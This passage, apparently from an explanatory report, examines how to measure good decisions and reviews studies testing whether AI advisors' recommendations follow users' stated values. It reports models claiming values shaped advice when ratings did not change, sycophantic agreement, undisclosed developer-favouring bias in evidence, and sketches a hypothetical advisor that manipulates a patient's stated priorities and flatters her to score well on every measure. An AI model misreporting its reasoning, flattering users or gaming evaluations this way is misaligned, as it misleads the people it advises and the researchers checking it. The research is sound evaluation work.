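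Better knowledge could therefore produce nearly all of the effect even if nobody changed their choice. The calculation doesn't establish that this happened, because the 70 percent and the 20 points are assumptions and some of the 21 trials may have measured congruence without a knowledge test. But it does show that the two reviews are compatible, since teaching people the facts could raise informed congruence a lot, while an exercise that helps a few more people act on their values would add only a few points.

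### When one measure improves and another does not

Individual trials show where the measures disagree better than pooled averages do. Witteman and colleagues summarise experiments, published by Holly Witteman and others in 2020, in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Listing pros and cons lowered decisional conflict but did not improve congruence, and the same was true of rating scales. Point allocation lowered conflict and improved congruence. Multicriteria decision analysis also improved congruence and, in the experiments that measured conflict, lowered it.

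A plausible explanation is that people can finish a list of pros and cons, or a set of sliders, feeling that they have thought the matter through without making any trade-offs. However, this does not fit well with the pooled finding that exercises requiring trade-offs did no better than others. A researcher who measured only decisional conflict would have judged all four exercises successful.

Other trials in the same review show different combinations. The table leaves out some of their outcomes.

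| Decision and participants | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Prenatal testing, 710 pregnant women | Knowledge, informed choice | Decisional conflict, regret |
| Starting drugs for high blood pressure, 217 adults | Knowledge, decisional conflict | Anxiety, intention, the decision itself |
| Enrolling a newborn in a genetic screening study, 1,000 current or prospective parents | Clarity of values, regret | Overall decisional conflict, intention |
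| End-of-life care, 99 people with advanced cancer | Communication about future care | Decisional conflict, well-being |

The trial on prenatal testing would look like a success if judged by informed choice, but a failure if judged by how clear people felt about their decisions. In the trial on end-of-life care, the intervention encouraged open discussion but also increased distress. This does not show that the discussions were a mistake, since people with advanced cancer might reasonably find it distressing to talk about what lies ahead, but measuring communication alone would have missed the increase in distress.

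Some of these disagreements may only reflect the size of the trials. Researchers need about 400 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in conflict of 0.20 standard deviations, the average in the pooled trials. A trial with 99 or 217 participants could easily miss a benefit of that size while detecting a larger effect on something else. Researchers can also report that one measure improved and another did not when the two effects are nearly the same size, because one narrowly reaches statistical significance and the other narrowly misses it. They have to compare the effects directly to show that an exercise affects two measures differently.

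Two statistics can lead to different conclusions from the same answers. In a 1997 trial, women over 70 discussed life-sustaining treatment, and researchers compared each woman's views with those of a relative or friend who might have to decide for her. Whether the discussion appeared to improve agreement depended on whether the researchers used percentage agreement or kappa.

### A closer look at the lung cancer experiment

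Yılmaz and colleagues asked 282 participants to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. Their conjoint exercise improved congruence but did not lower decisional conflict or make people feel clearer about their values. This is the opposite of the pattern in the experiments with pros and cons and rating scales.

The researchers randomly assigned 99 people to no exercise, 95 to a ranking exercise and 88 to a conjoint exercise. In the conjoint exercise, people compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments and rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one to the other. The program chose each new pair based on their earlier answers. Afterwards, it showed them which attributes mattered most to them, but not which treatment those attributes favoured.

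| Average score | No exercise | Ranking | Conjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | 20.2 | 20.7 | 24.6 |
| Felt clarity about values (0 to 100, higher is clearer) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.8 |
| Preference (0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy) | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Chance could explain the differences in conflict and clarity. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a three-point fall in conflict, but the conjoint exercise probably did not cause one, because average conflict was about four points higher with it than with no exercise. Scores also had little room to improve, because people who did no exercise already averaged less than 25 for conflict, in the range that O'Connor associates with carrying out a decision.

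An average near zero may also result from opposite effects in different groups. Among people who considered themselves poor with numbers, those who did the conjoint exercise had less conflict and felt clearer than those who did no exercise. Among people who considered themselves good with numbers, the exercise had the reverse effect. Yılmaz and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

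The result for congruence looks much stronger. The odds that a person's preferred treatment matched their values were about 2.4 times as high with the conjoint exercise as without an exercise, and 1.9 times as high as with ranking. But the researchers devised this measure after the fact, partly because they had already seen that the exercise affected which treatment people preferred. They had to decide which attributes counted and how to derive an expected treatment from them, and different decisions might have produced a different result.

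The researchers also worked out the expected treatment differently in the conjoint group, which could have made that group appear more congruent even if the exercise had not helped anyone choose. In the paired comparisons, the description on the left always represented radiotherapy and the one on the right always represented surgery, so the exercise closely resembled the final choice between the two treatments, much more than ranking separate attributes did. People's answers are more likely to agree when the questions are similar.

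The group without an exercise also ranked the attributes later, after a survey in which they had already stated which treatment they preferred. If they adjusted their rankings to fit that preference, their congruence would have been too high, and the true advantage of the conjoint exercise would be larger than it appeared. But people may rank carelessly after a long survey, which would make their congruence too low. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

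The report of the experiment describes the change in treatment preference as a shift towards radiotherapy, but the averages on its own scale moved towards surgery. If most people's main attribute favoured surgery, anything that made surgery more popular would increase the number of matches. Suppose the attributes favour surgery for 70 of every 100 people, and the share who prefer surgery rises from 40 to 55 percent for reasons unrelated to their values. The number of matches would rise from 46 to 52, an odds ratio of about 1.3. This is well below 2.4, so the shift could explain only part of the result.

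Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that people may think they know what matters to them only because they have just read about the options. If so, congruence would be a better sign of clear values than feeling clear about them. But their congruence measure is too weak to show whether this is right. In a better test, all three groups would answer the same question about what mattered most before stating a preference, and one rule would determine which treatment each answer favoured.

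### Later satisfaction and health

When two measures disagree, one way to choose between them is to see which better predicts how people fare later, but few trials collect the necessary data. Of the 273 measures in the trials that Trenaman and colleagues reviewed, only seven assessed regret and only eight assessed whether people kept to their chosen option.

Nineteen trials in the 2017 edition of the Cochrane review measured satisfaction with the choice. Four found that people who used a decision aid were more satisfied, and 15 found no significant difference. In the trials with comparable scales, the median scores were 82.5 percent with an aid and 80.0 percent without one, so most people were satisfied either way. People with and without aids also did not appear to differ in anxiety or health.

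A better match between values and choice may still have a later benefit that these results miss, because most people in a trial would probably choose the same option with or without an aid. Suppose an aid leads 18 more people in every 100 to make a congruent choice, as in the 2024 review, and each of them has 15 points less regret as a result. Average regret would fall by only 2.7 points, which is within the review's confidence interval. If much of the increase in informed congruence came from better knowledge, fewer people would have changed their choice. If only four in every 100 did, average regret would fall by 0.6 points, which few trials could detect.

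Cohort studies avoid this dilution by comparing people whose choices matched their preferences with people whose choices did not. In a 2018 study of orthopaedic patients, Karen Sepucha and others found better health outcomes among those who had made informed, patient-centred decisions, meaning that they knew the main facts and had the treatment they preferred. Because the researchers followed patients over time, later health could not have altered the patients' earlier answers, as it could have in the breast surgery survey, which asked women about their goals long after the decision.

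But a cohort study cannot easily show that the good decision caused the good outcome. Suppose one of Ruth's neighbours also wants a new knee but has heart disease, so her surgeon refuses to operate. She counts as a mismatch because she didn't get the treatment she preferred, and a year later she may be in worse health because of her heart. Researchers can adjust for heart disease if they have recorded it. It is much harder to adjust for everything else that might help a patient learn the facts, get the treatment she wants and recover well, such as education, an attentive surgeon or a family that comes to appointments.

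Randomized trials of values exercises could provide better evidence if they followed people for long enough, but the results so far conflict. According to Witteman and colleagues, a conjoint exercise reduced regret and increased satisfaction with the decision among 743 people with early prostate cancer. The same type of exercise did neither among 374 women with abnormal uterine bleeding. In Feldman-Stewart and colleagues' trial, men who did values exercises later had less regret than the other men, but their decisional conflict had not fallen any further, so a researcher who relied on conflict scores would have missed the benefit.

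To test whether a better fit between values and choice produces such benefits, researchers would need to give both groups the same information and only one group the exercise. They would record everyone's values in the same way before the choice, then follow participants for at least a year. If the exercise group made more congruent choices and later had less regret, a better fit would be a plausible explanation. But the exercise might also help people accept a bad result by giving them reasons they can remember.

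## Whether an AI advisor's recommendations follow the user's stated values

Suppose Ruth describes her knee problem to an AI advisor (a language model that people consult about their own decisions) and asks whether to have surgery. Researchers can test the advice before she acts on it. They keep her age, the condition of her knee and her odds of each outcome the same, change only what she says matters to her, and check whether the recommendation moves in the right direction and far enough. The advisor should favor surgery more strongly if she says she wants as much pain relief as possible, and less strongly if she says she can't face weeks of recovery.

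This test applies values-choice concordance to the advice instead of the choice, which avoids some of the problems with measuring people. The researchers write the values themselves, so nobody can revise them afterwards to fit the treatment. They can also give a model the same case many times, which they can't do with a patient. But the test takes the stated values as given, and it doesn't show what Ruth would do with the advice.

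### Thirteen versions of the same patient

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a test of this kind on four models acting as assistants to a physician. The two cases came from the records of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

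Basu added one statement of the patient's preferences to each case. Eight of the statements should make the recommended treatment more or less aggressive:

| Subject | Should make treatment less aggressive | Should make treatment more aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Quality of life matters more | Wants to live as long as possible |
| Risk | Wants the safest option | Will accept higher risks for a better outcome |
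| Cost | Needs a cheaper option | Cost is not a concern |
| Type of treatment | Wants natural approaches first | Prefers conventional medicine |

Four more statements had no expected direction. They covered whether the patient wanted to hear every option or be told what to do, and whether she could manage a complex treatment plan. In a control condition, the patient stated no preferences. Testing all 13 conditions on two cases with four models gave 104 trials.

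In each trial, the model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5. Basu calculated four measures from the answers. The default value orientation is the average rating when the patient states no preferences. The value sensitivity index is the size of the change from that default, as a share of the largest change the scale allows:

value sensitivity index = |rating with the statement − rating without it| ÷ 4

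If a model rates its recommendation 3 by default and 4 after the patient says she will accept higher risks, the index is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. A move from 3 to 2 would also give 0.25, although it goes the wrong way. The directional concordance rate therefore counts how many of the eight directional statements moved the rating as expected. The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model reported acknowledging the patient's values.

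| Model | Default aggressiveness | Value sensitivity index | Directional concordance | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.750 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.750 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.625 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.000 | 100% |

The models' self-reported rate of acknowledging the patient's values was 100 percent, yet their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu also describes this as 3 to 7 percent of the maximum possible shift, but the maximum is 4 points, so the correct figure is about 13 to 27 percent, which matches the index of 0.13 to 0.27. The mistake may have come from dividing the index by four a second time.

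The test of whether models acknowledged a patient's values was easy to pass, because Basu's instructions told them to integrate any stated preferences into their reasoning. Each model then filled in a true-or-false field about whether it had acknowledged those preferences. In a second field, GPT-5.2 reported every time that the patient's values had influenced its recommendation, including in the two cases where the patient said cost was no concern and the rating did not change.

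Basu tried six prompts, and none produced a statistically significant change in the index. When Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected its decision, its index on the heart case fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. When Basu had it score each treatment against several criteria, the index rose to 0.229.

### When the advice should stay where it is

Some of the gap between acknowledging values and acting on them may come from the rating scale. A patient who needs a cheaper treatment could be offered a cheaper drug that is just as aggressive as the first one. The advice would follow her values, but her index would be 0.

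The scores also depend on the starting rating. Claude and Gemini began at 2, so a patient who asked for the safest option could lower the rating by only one point, for an index of at most 0.25. If the default advice was already cautious enough for her, the rating should not have moved, but the directional concordance rate counts the lack of movement as a failure.

Basu's results for each statement suggest that this lowered the scores. Claude failed on two of the eight directional statements and Gemini on three, and the rating did not change in any of the five failures. Four of these failures were on statements that called for less aggressive treatment. When patients wanted to live as long as possible or would accept higher risks, both models raised their ratings by an average of two points. In a fairer test, clinicians would judge whether the final recommendation suits the patient's values,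 regardless of the model's initial rating.

Some of the expected directions are also doubtful. A patient who says cost is no concern hasn't asked for more aggressive treatment, and one who prefers conventional medicine may already be getting it.

Basu presents the experiment as a pilot, and it is too small to rank the models. Each model saw each condition once per case, and Claude's lead over Gemini in directional concordance comes from a single statement. No clinician checked the aggressiveness ratings. Developers have since replaced all four models. Above all, the index has no target value, so nobody can say whether 0.27 is too low, about right or too high.

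### The values a model starts with

A model's defaults matter most to people who never say what they value. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred these defaults from models' decisions instead of asking the models to describe them. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or letting him go. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 physicians answered each dilemma once.

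The researchers labelled each recommendation by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or was neutral towards (0) each of four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. For each principle, they subtracted one recommendation's label from the other's. They then used a regression to estimate how much weight each principle had in the model's choices. A model that keeps rejecting the option that does better on autonomy will have a low weight for autonomy.

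GPT-5.2 and three other models gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These figures depend heavily on how the cases are labelled. When other physicians relabelled them, only two of the twelve models kept the same order of priorities, although mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

The models' recommendations also varied much less than the physicians'. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same recommendation. In 82 percent of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. A patient who asks the same model again therefore probably won't hear a different view, as they might from a second doctor.

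Chandak and colleagues also tested whether three of the models responded to values in the case description. Reversing the sentences that stated the values changed 23 percent of decisions. Rerunning the original text changed 3 percent, and rewording the sentences without changing their meaning changed less than 9 percent. Basu's experiment lacks this comparison, so some of the shifts it found could be reactions to adding any sentence, whatever its content. A rate of 23 percent isn't necessarily too low, because a patient's changed wishes may not outweigh everything else in the case.

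### Money, work and everyday dilemmas

Outside medicine, the best-studied case is investment advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients, then used statistical models to find which parts of a profile predicted the recommended investments. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, drew on the profile more evenly.

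Such an advisor would look very responsive in a test that changed only the client's tolerance for risk, but much less responsive in one that changed when she needed the money. Ross and Lo argue that a model that mentions a whole profile but bases its recommendations on one or two features gives only the appearance of personal advice. For Ruth, a proper test would separately change how much pain relief, surgical risk and recovery time matter to her, since an advisor could closely follow her stated values on pain and ignore the rest.

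Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested a language model's advice on everyday dilemmas in which two values conflict. They took the values of 152 people from a survey and had a second language model rate how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. They compared how the values ranked in the survey and in the advice, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

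| What the advising model received | Correlation with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 0.13 |
| The user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The user's full value profile | 0.29 |
| Only the values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 |

Describing all of a user's values worked less well than picking out the few that mattered. Extra training raised the correlation to 0.52. The match was worst for people who put achievement, status or power first, perhaps because developers train models to give caring and cautious answers. The main results come from a small model released in 2024, though a larger one showed the same pattern.

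This correlation measures whether an answer acknowledges the user's values more than whether its recommendation follows them. An answer could praise ambition and still recommend turning down the promotion. Human readers also noticed little difference when the prompt named the relevant values, rating those values only 0.19 points more prominent on a six-point scale.

Research on relationship dilemmas has mostly studied which values models favour by default. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) examined this in everyday dilemmas where models had to choose a side. It warns that advice that consistently favours autonomy and opportunity over care and stable relationships could change how people make such choices.

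A single answer may also misrepresent how a model responds over a conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three older open models in ten-turn conversations with simulated users. By default, the models favoured independence over security and concern for others over personal power. Users could reverse the second preference by pushing for power, but pushing for security did not reverse the first.

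Liscio and colleagues also instructed some models to promote the value opposite to the user's. In most of these conversations, whichever of the two values matched the model's default prevailed, and effects that looked strong early on often faded or reversed. The researchers measured values from the models' internal activity, so their results do not show whether the recommendations changed. The results are still a good reason to test an advisor's last answer as well as its first.

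### How far the advice should move

How much an advisor's recommendation should change with a patient's stated values depends on how close the choice was. The weighted sum clearly favoured exercise for Ruth, so an advisor that switched to surgery because she mentioned one bad night would be overreacting. For the patient whose ratings left the two treatments tied, a one-point change should be enough to switch the recommendation. An average shift across many cases therefore doesn't show whether the advice changed in the right ones. The right amount of change also depends on how values should be combined, since the top-attribute rule favours surgery for Ruth.

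*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) starts with how reliably people report their values. In an American survey, 41 percent of households gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks when asked again two years later. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, presenting each household twice and changing only the answer about risk.

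Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating the same prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points. By a measure like Basu's, these models are very sensitive to stated values. But some answers probably changed only because of noise, such as a passing mood, and the advice changed with them.

A standard result from the theory of testing gives one estimate of how much a changed answer should count:

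weight = (reliability − share explained by other facts) ÷ (1 − share explained by other facts)

Reliability here is the correlation between a person's two answers, which was 0.47. Age, income and the other facts in the profile explained 0.21 of the variation in answers. The weight is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 0.33, so a one-level change in an answer should change the estimate of the person's attitude by a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

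That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two surveys, so some people may really have become more cautious. If the reliability were 0.8, higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, six models' recommendations would still move 30 to 50 percent too far, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's would be about right. The standard also doesn't test whether each model is right about how attitude should affect investments, so advice could meet it and still be bad.

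Telling the models that answers about risk are unreliable made some of them steadier, but it also raised the share of savings they recommended putting in stocks from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had refused to take any financial risk. That might be a useful correction for a client who had ticked the wrong box, but it overrode the values of anyone who meant the answer.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test where a client's answer differed by one level from her previous one, the recommendation moved by an average of 33.5 points if the models advised at once. It moved by only 1.9 points if the advisor first asked about the difference and the client said she had made a mistake. When she said the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it had without the question. Real clients will often give vaguer replies than the scripted ones. Still, a test that allows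 only one answer would penalise an advisor for asking Ruth whether her bad night had changed her mind, which is probably the best thing the advisor could do.

AI advisors that store earlier conversations can also give too much weight to preferences that are irrelevant to the current question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who once said he likes a lively home full of people and now wants to buy something for his moody cat. The stored preference made words about liveliness and reunions much more likely to appear in the answer. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this problem, found that adding memory made the problem worse in every model. Researchers should therefore include some user statements that ought to make no difference to the advice, and count any change as an error.

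### Advisors that do not recommend

An AI advisor could describe the options without recommending one, as decision aids traditionally do. It would then score 0 on any index of how far its recommendation moves with the user's stated values, however good its descriptions were. Researchers would instead have to check whether it describes the tradeoffs completely, accurately and evenly.

To check completeness, researchers could list what Ruth needs to know about each treatment. With three attributes and two treatments, the list has six items, and an answer that leaves out the risk of surgery still covers five. The missing item might be the one that would have changed her mind, so researchers should report what is missing as well as the percentage covered. To check accuracy, they would compare each figure in the answer with the best evidence for patients like her.

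An answer can be complete and accurate but still describe the two treatments unevenly, for example by giving the success rate for surgery but the failure rate for exercise. Researchers could check whether an answer describes both treatments in the same terms and in equal detail, and whether its content stays the same when the question lists them in reverse order.

Chandak and colleagues use a measure close to this. For each of the two recommendations, they calculated the share of its supporting values that the model's answer mentioned, then averaged the two shares. The models scored 0.86 out of 1, but 0.61 when the researchers measured how much of the answer discussed those values instead of whether it mentioned them. The researchers suggest that models write more about the side they end up recommending.

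However, an average score can't show whether an answer treats both sides evenly, because scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as two scores of 0.6. The gap between the two scores would be a better measure. An answer can also mention a value without describing the tradeoff. For example, it could discuss Ruth's right to choose at length and never tell her how often knee replacements become infected.

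An AI advisor can also steer people through its choice of evidence. In one test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user is considering a move to a less interesting job at another company and asks only for research on how much it matters that a job is interesting. The researchers changed the company names, which should not affect the evidence presented, and measured how strongly the answers presented interesting work as important.

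The results resembled those from the researchers' questions about AI companies, where Claude models favoured their developer, Anthropic, and GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI. Betley and colleagues caution against using their tests to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. Most of the models never mentioned a possible bias to the user. A user would have had little chance of noticing it, because each answer could look reasonable on its own. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared many answers to the same question with different company names.

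Researchers could apply the same method to Ruth's knee decision by having her say that she is leaning towards surgery in half of the conversations and towards exercise in the other half. If she says that recovery worries her, the advisor can reasonably discuss recovery first and in more detail. But it should give her the same complication rate in every conversation, even when she sounds keen on the operation.

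## What AI advice does to the people who decide with it

Even if an AI advisor adjusted its recommendation perfectly to what Ruth says about her knee, she might ignore it, follow it without thinking or come to regret it. Researchers can learn how AI advice affects people only by studying those who use it. Several teams have done this, measuring outcomes that range from how clear people felt about their decision to their well-being weeks later. None of the studies below compared people's choices with a record of their values made beforehand.

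### Feeling clear and feeling prepared

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, let young adults talk to simulations of their older selves. The 192 participants, Americans aged 18 to 28, each named two options they were torn between, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. A program aged their photograph by 30 years and cloned their voice, and a language model played their older self, who had taken one of the paths and could describe how well it had turned out. A control group thought about the decision without any AI. After 7 to 10 minutes of conversation, participants said which option they preferred.

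| Future selves in the conversation | Change in preference | With future selves | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, plus one with a new option | Chose the new option or another alternative | 20.0% | 2.7% |

According to the abstract, one-sided conversations significantly increased shifts towards the option they presented, but the reported p-values are 0.068 and 0.054. Even these look too low. Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the first row represents 7 people against 3, and a standard two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.3.

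Participants also completed the DCS before and after the conversation, and using it as an outcome assumes the felt-clarity view. The change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Within the group that met only the Option B self, conflict fell by about 4 points on the 0 to 100 scale and uncertainty fell by about 12. We would expect this from a one-sided advisor if the false-clarity objection is right, but a fall within one group of 39 people is weak evidence, especially as there was no significant fall in the group that met only the Option A self. The experiment ended the same day and recorded only intentions.

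When an AI advisor suggests a new option, it creates a measurement problem that ordinary decision aids rarely have. If a simulated self suggests becoming a bioengineering professor to someone torn between medicine and engineering, researchers who listed attributes for only those two careers have no score for the third. An advisor that finds a better option may be very helpful, but a concordance measure with a fixed list of options would not capture that benefit.

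Feeling prepared is a similar kind of outcome. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a structured chatbot in Google's health app that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by explaining what to expect and drawing up questions to ask. The control group used the same language model with minimal instructions. Among the 802 American adults analysed, survey answers given straight after the chat favoured the structured chatbot.

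| Share giving a positive answer | Structured chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% |

These questions combine the felt-clarity view with people's own reports of how soundly they deliberated. As with the Preparation for Decision Making Scale, people were partly rating the tool. Three doctors also rated 272 of the conversations, without knowing which chatbot was used, so the trial could check users' impressions. The doctors judged 67.2 percent of the structured conversations comprehensive at every step, against 50.6 percent of the others. Users' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Tan and colleagues tested for correlations above 0.30, so weaker links may exist, but how prepared people felt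 was clearly a poor guide to how good their preparation was.

The trial did not record what anyone decided, and its follow-up was very small. After 14 days the researchers had 95 replies, 59 of them from people who had seen a clinician. About seven in ten in each group had raised the topics they had prepared, but the control group's figure comes from only 13 people.

### What people do with the advice

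Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how much of a real £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 included the people who served as advisors.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence intervals are wide enough that AI advice could have lowered donations by roughly £10, a third of the average without advice. People in the advice groups also named a provisional amount before the conversation, while the others went straight to their decision. Naming an amount can commit people to it, so the comparison with no advice measures the combined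 effect of naming an amount and receiving advice.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice as more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advice, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. A study that had collected only these ratings would have reported a large benefit of AI over human advice, even though the decisions hardly differed.

Using donation size as a measure doesn't require accepting any of the five views of a good decision. Like the number of patients who have an operation, donation size measures influence and can't show whether anyone decided well.

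In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked 2,302 British adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group.

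Following advice about a problem brought no measurable advantage over following advice about a hobby. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who did not, and this was equally true whether the advice concerned a problem or a hobby. People who are ready to make changes may both follow suggestions and feel better for other reasons.

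Well-being, like later health, is measured after the decision, so it has the same weaknesses as an outcome, and three weeks is a short time to judge a change of job. Advice on a personal problem did no more for well-being than a chat about something like gardening or football, but the study had no group that didn't talk to an AI, so it is unclear whether either was better than nothing.

In one study, three quarters of people reported acting on AI advice, while in the other, the advice barely affected how much people gave away. This may be partly because it is easy to claim in a survey that you followed advice, and partly because the advice often resembled what people already had in mind, so they could follow it without changing their plans. When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested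 an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors.

### Regret over five days and in ordinary use

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that measured regret among other outcomes. For five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships. The model had either no prior information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a summary of a survey they had filled in. Regret about the information they had shared or the decisions they had made during the study did not differ between the groups. This is a narrower question than whether people regret how they handled a conflict in a relationship, and most such decisions have little time to go wrong in five days.

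People in all three groups also felt closer to the model each day and became more willing to take its advice. After the trial, those who had used the version without personal information, or the one with a memory, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. A single 20-minute session could miss such changes. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks and found that they used language models throughout their care, to make sense of medical information and prepare for talking to clinicians as well as to help with decisions.

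In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for regret in ordinary AI use. They used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for cases in which the AI might have distorted a person's beliefs, replaced their value judgments or taken over decisions that depended on their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of these problems.

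In some conversations, users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers counted such remarks as evidence that a person had acted against her own values, so the study combines two views of a good decision, that the person doesn't regret it and that it fits her values. They found evidence of such actions in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 in the sample.

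That figure is a minimum, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts only people who voiced their regret in the same conversation. Someone who sends a harsh message and loses a friend days later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. A user who still believes a false story the AI encouraged won't feel regret yet. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether people regret AI-drafted messages more often than messages they write themselves or copy from a friend.

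### How an advisor could raise every score without helping

Suppose a developer trains an AI advisor to do well on all the usual measures, and it recommends surgery to everyone with Ruth's condition. It asks her to picture the walks she is missing, then asks what matters to her. She rates pain relief 10, surgical risk 3 and recovery 2, instead of the 9, 8 and 7 she would have given before. With the same performance scores, surgery now earns 11.0 points and exercise 9.8. Both the recommendation and her choice fit her stated values.

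The advisor also teaches Ruth the facts that knowledge tests usually cover. It tells her that she has thought about this more carefully than most people, so she feels sure. After the operation, it reminds her of the good reasons she had. Even though the advisor would have recommended surgery whatever she cared about, she could score well on knowledge, concordance, decisional conflict and regret. She could also score well on deliberation if researchers ask whether she weighed the pros and cons.

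None of the studies above shows an advisor doing all this, and the evidence for each step varies. The screening trials showed that a short exercise can change which attribute people call most important. Those trials used fixed questionnaires, so they didn't test whether a conversation could move people's ratings as far in a direction somebody has chosen. It is reasonable to infer that it could, because people often construct their preferences as they answer, and a conversation can adapt to each answer.

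An advisor can also produce a good fit by agreeing with whatever the person already prefers. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In the donation experiment, the AI affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors, and never openly challenged a plan. If researchers learned Ruth's preference from the conversation and compared it with her choice, a sycophantic advisor would score well by encouraging her. The agreement is well documented, but Maier and colleagues did not calculate a concordance score, so the effect on such a score is an inference.

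The best evidence on certainty comes from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that chatbots tended to side with users even when they described harmful or illegal behaviour. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Being sure that one is right in a quarrel is similar to the certainty that lowers a DCS score. But these people were judging something already done, while Ruth is choosing between treatments. The experiments also did not use the DCS, so a trial would have to show that flattery lowers her score.

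People do not seem to guard against this. In the donation experiment, people who found their advisor more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisors. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The advisors that most need checking could therefore get better satisfaction ratings, and developers who train models on users' approval may make the problem worse.

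The claim that an AI's reasons can reduce regret is the most speculative. It relies on decision justification theory and on a language model's ability to justify almost any choice. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery, but only in an exploratory analysis, and their overall measure of sycophancy was not linked to following advice. None of these studies tested whether reasons supplied by an AI reduce regret months later.

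### A trial with a deliberately one-sided advisor

Researchers could include an advisor they know to be one-sided, to find out which measures readily give misleading results. The decision would have to be real, so that participants live with the result, but minor enough that a poor choice does little harm. One possibility is a free three-month language course, taken either in a weekly evening class or online. The two versions differ in company, flexibility of hours, contact with a teacher and travel time.

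1. Everyone reads the same factsheet about both versions of the course.
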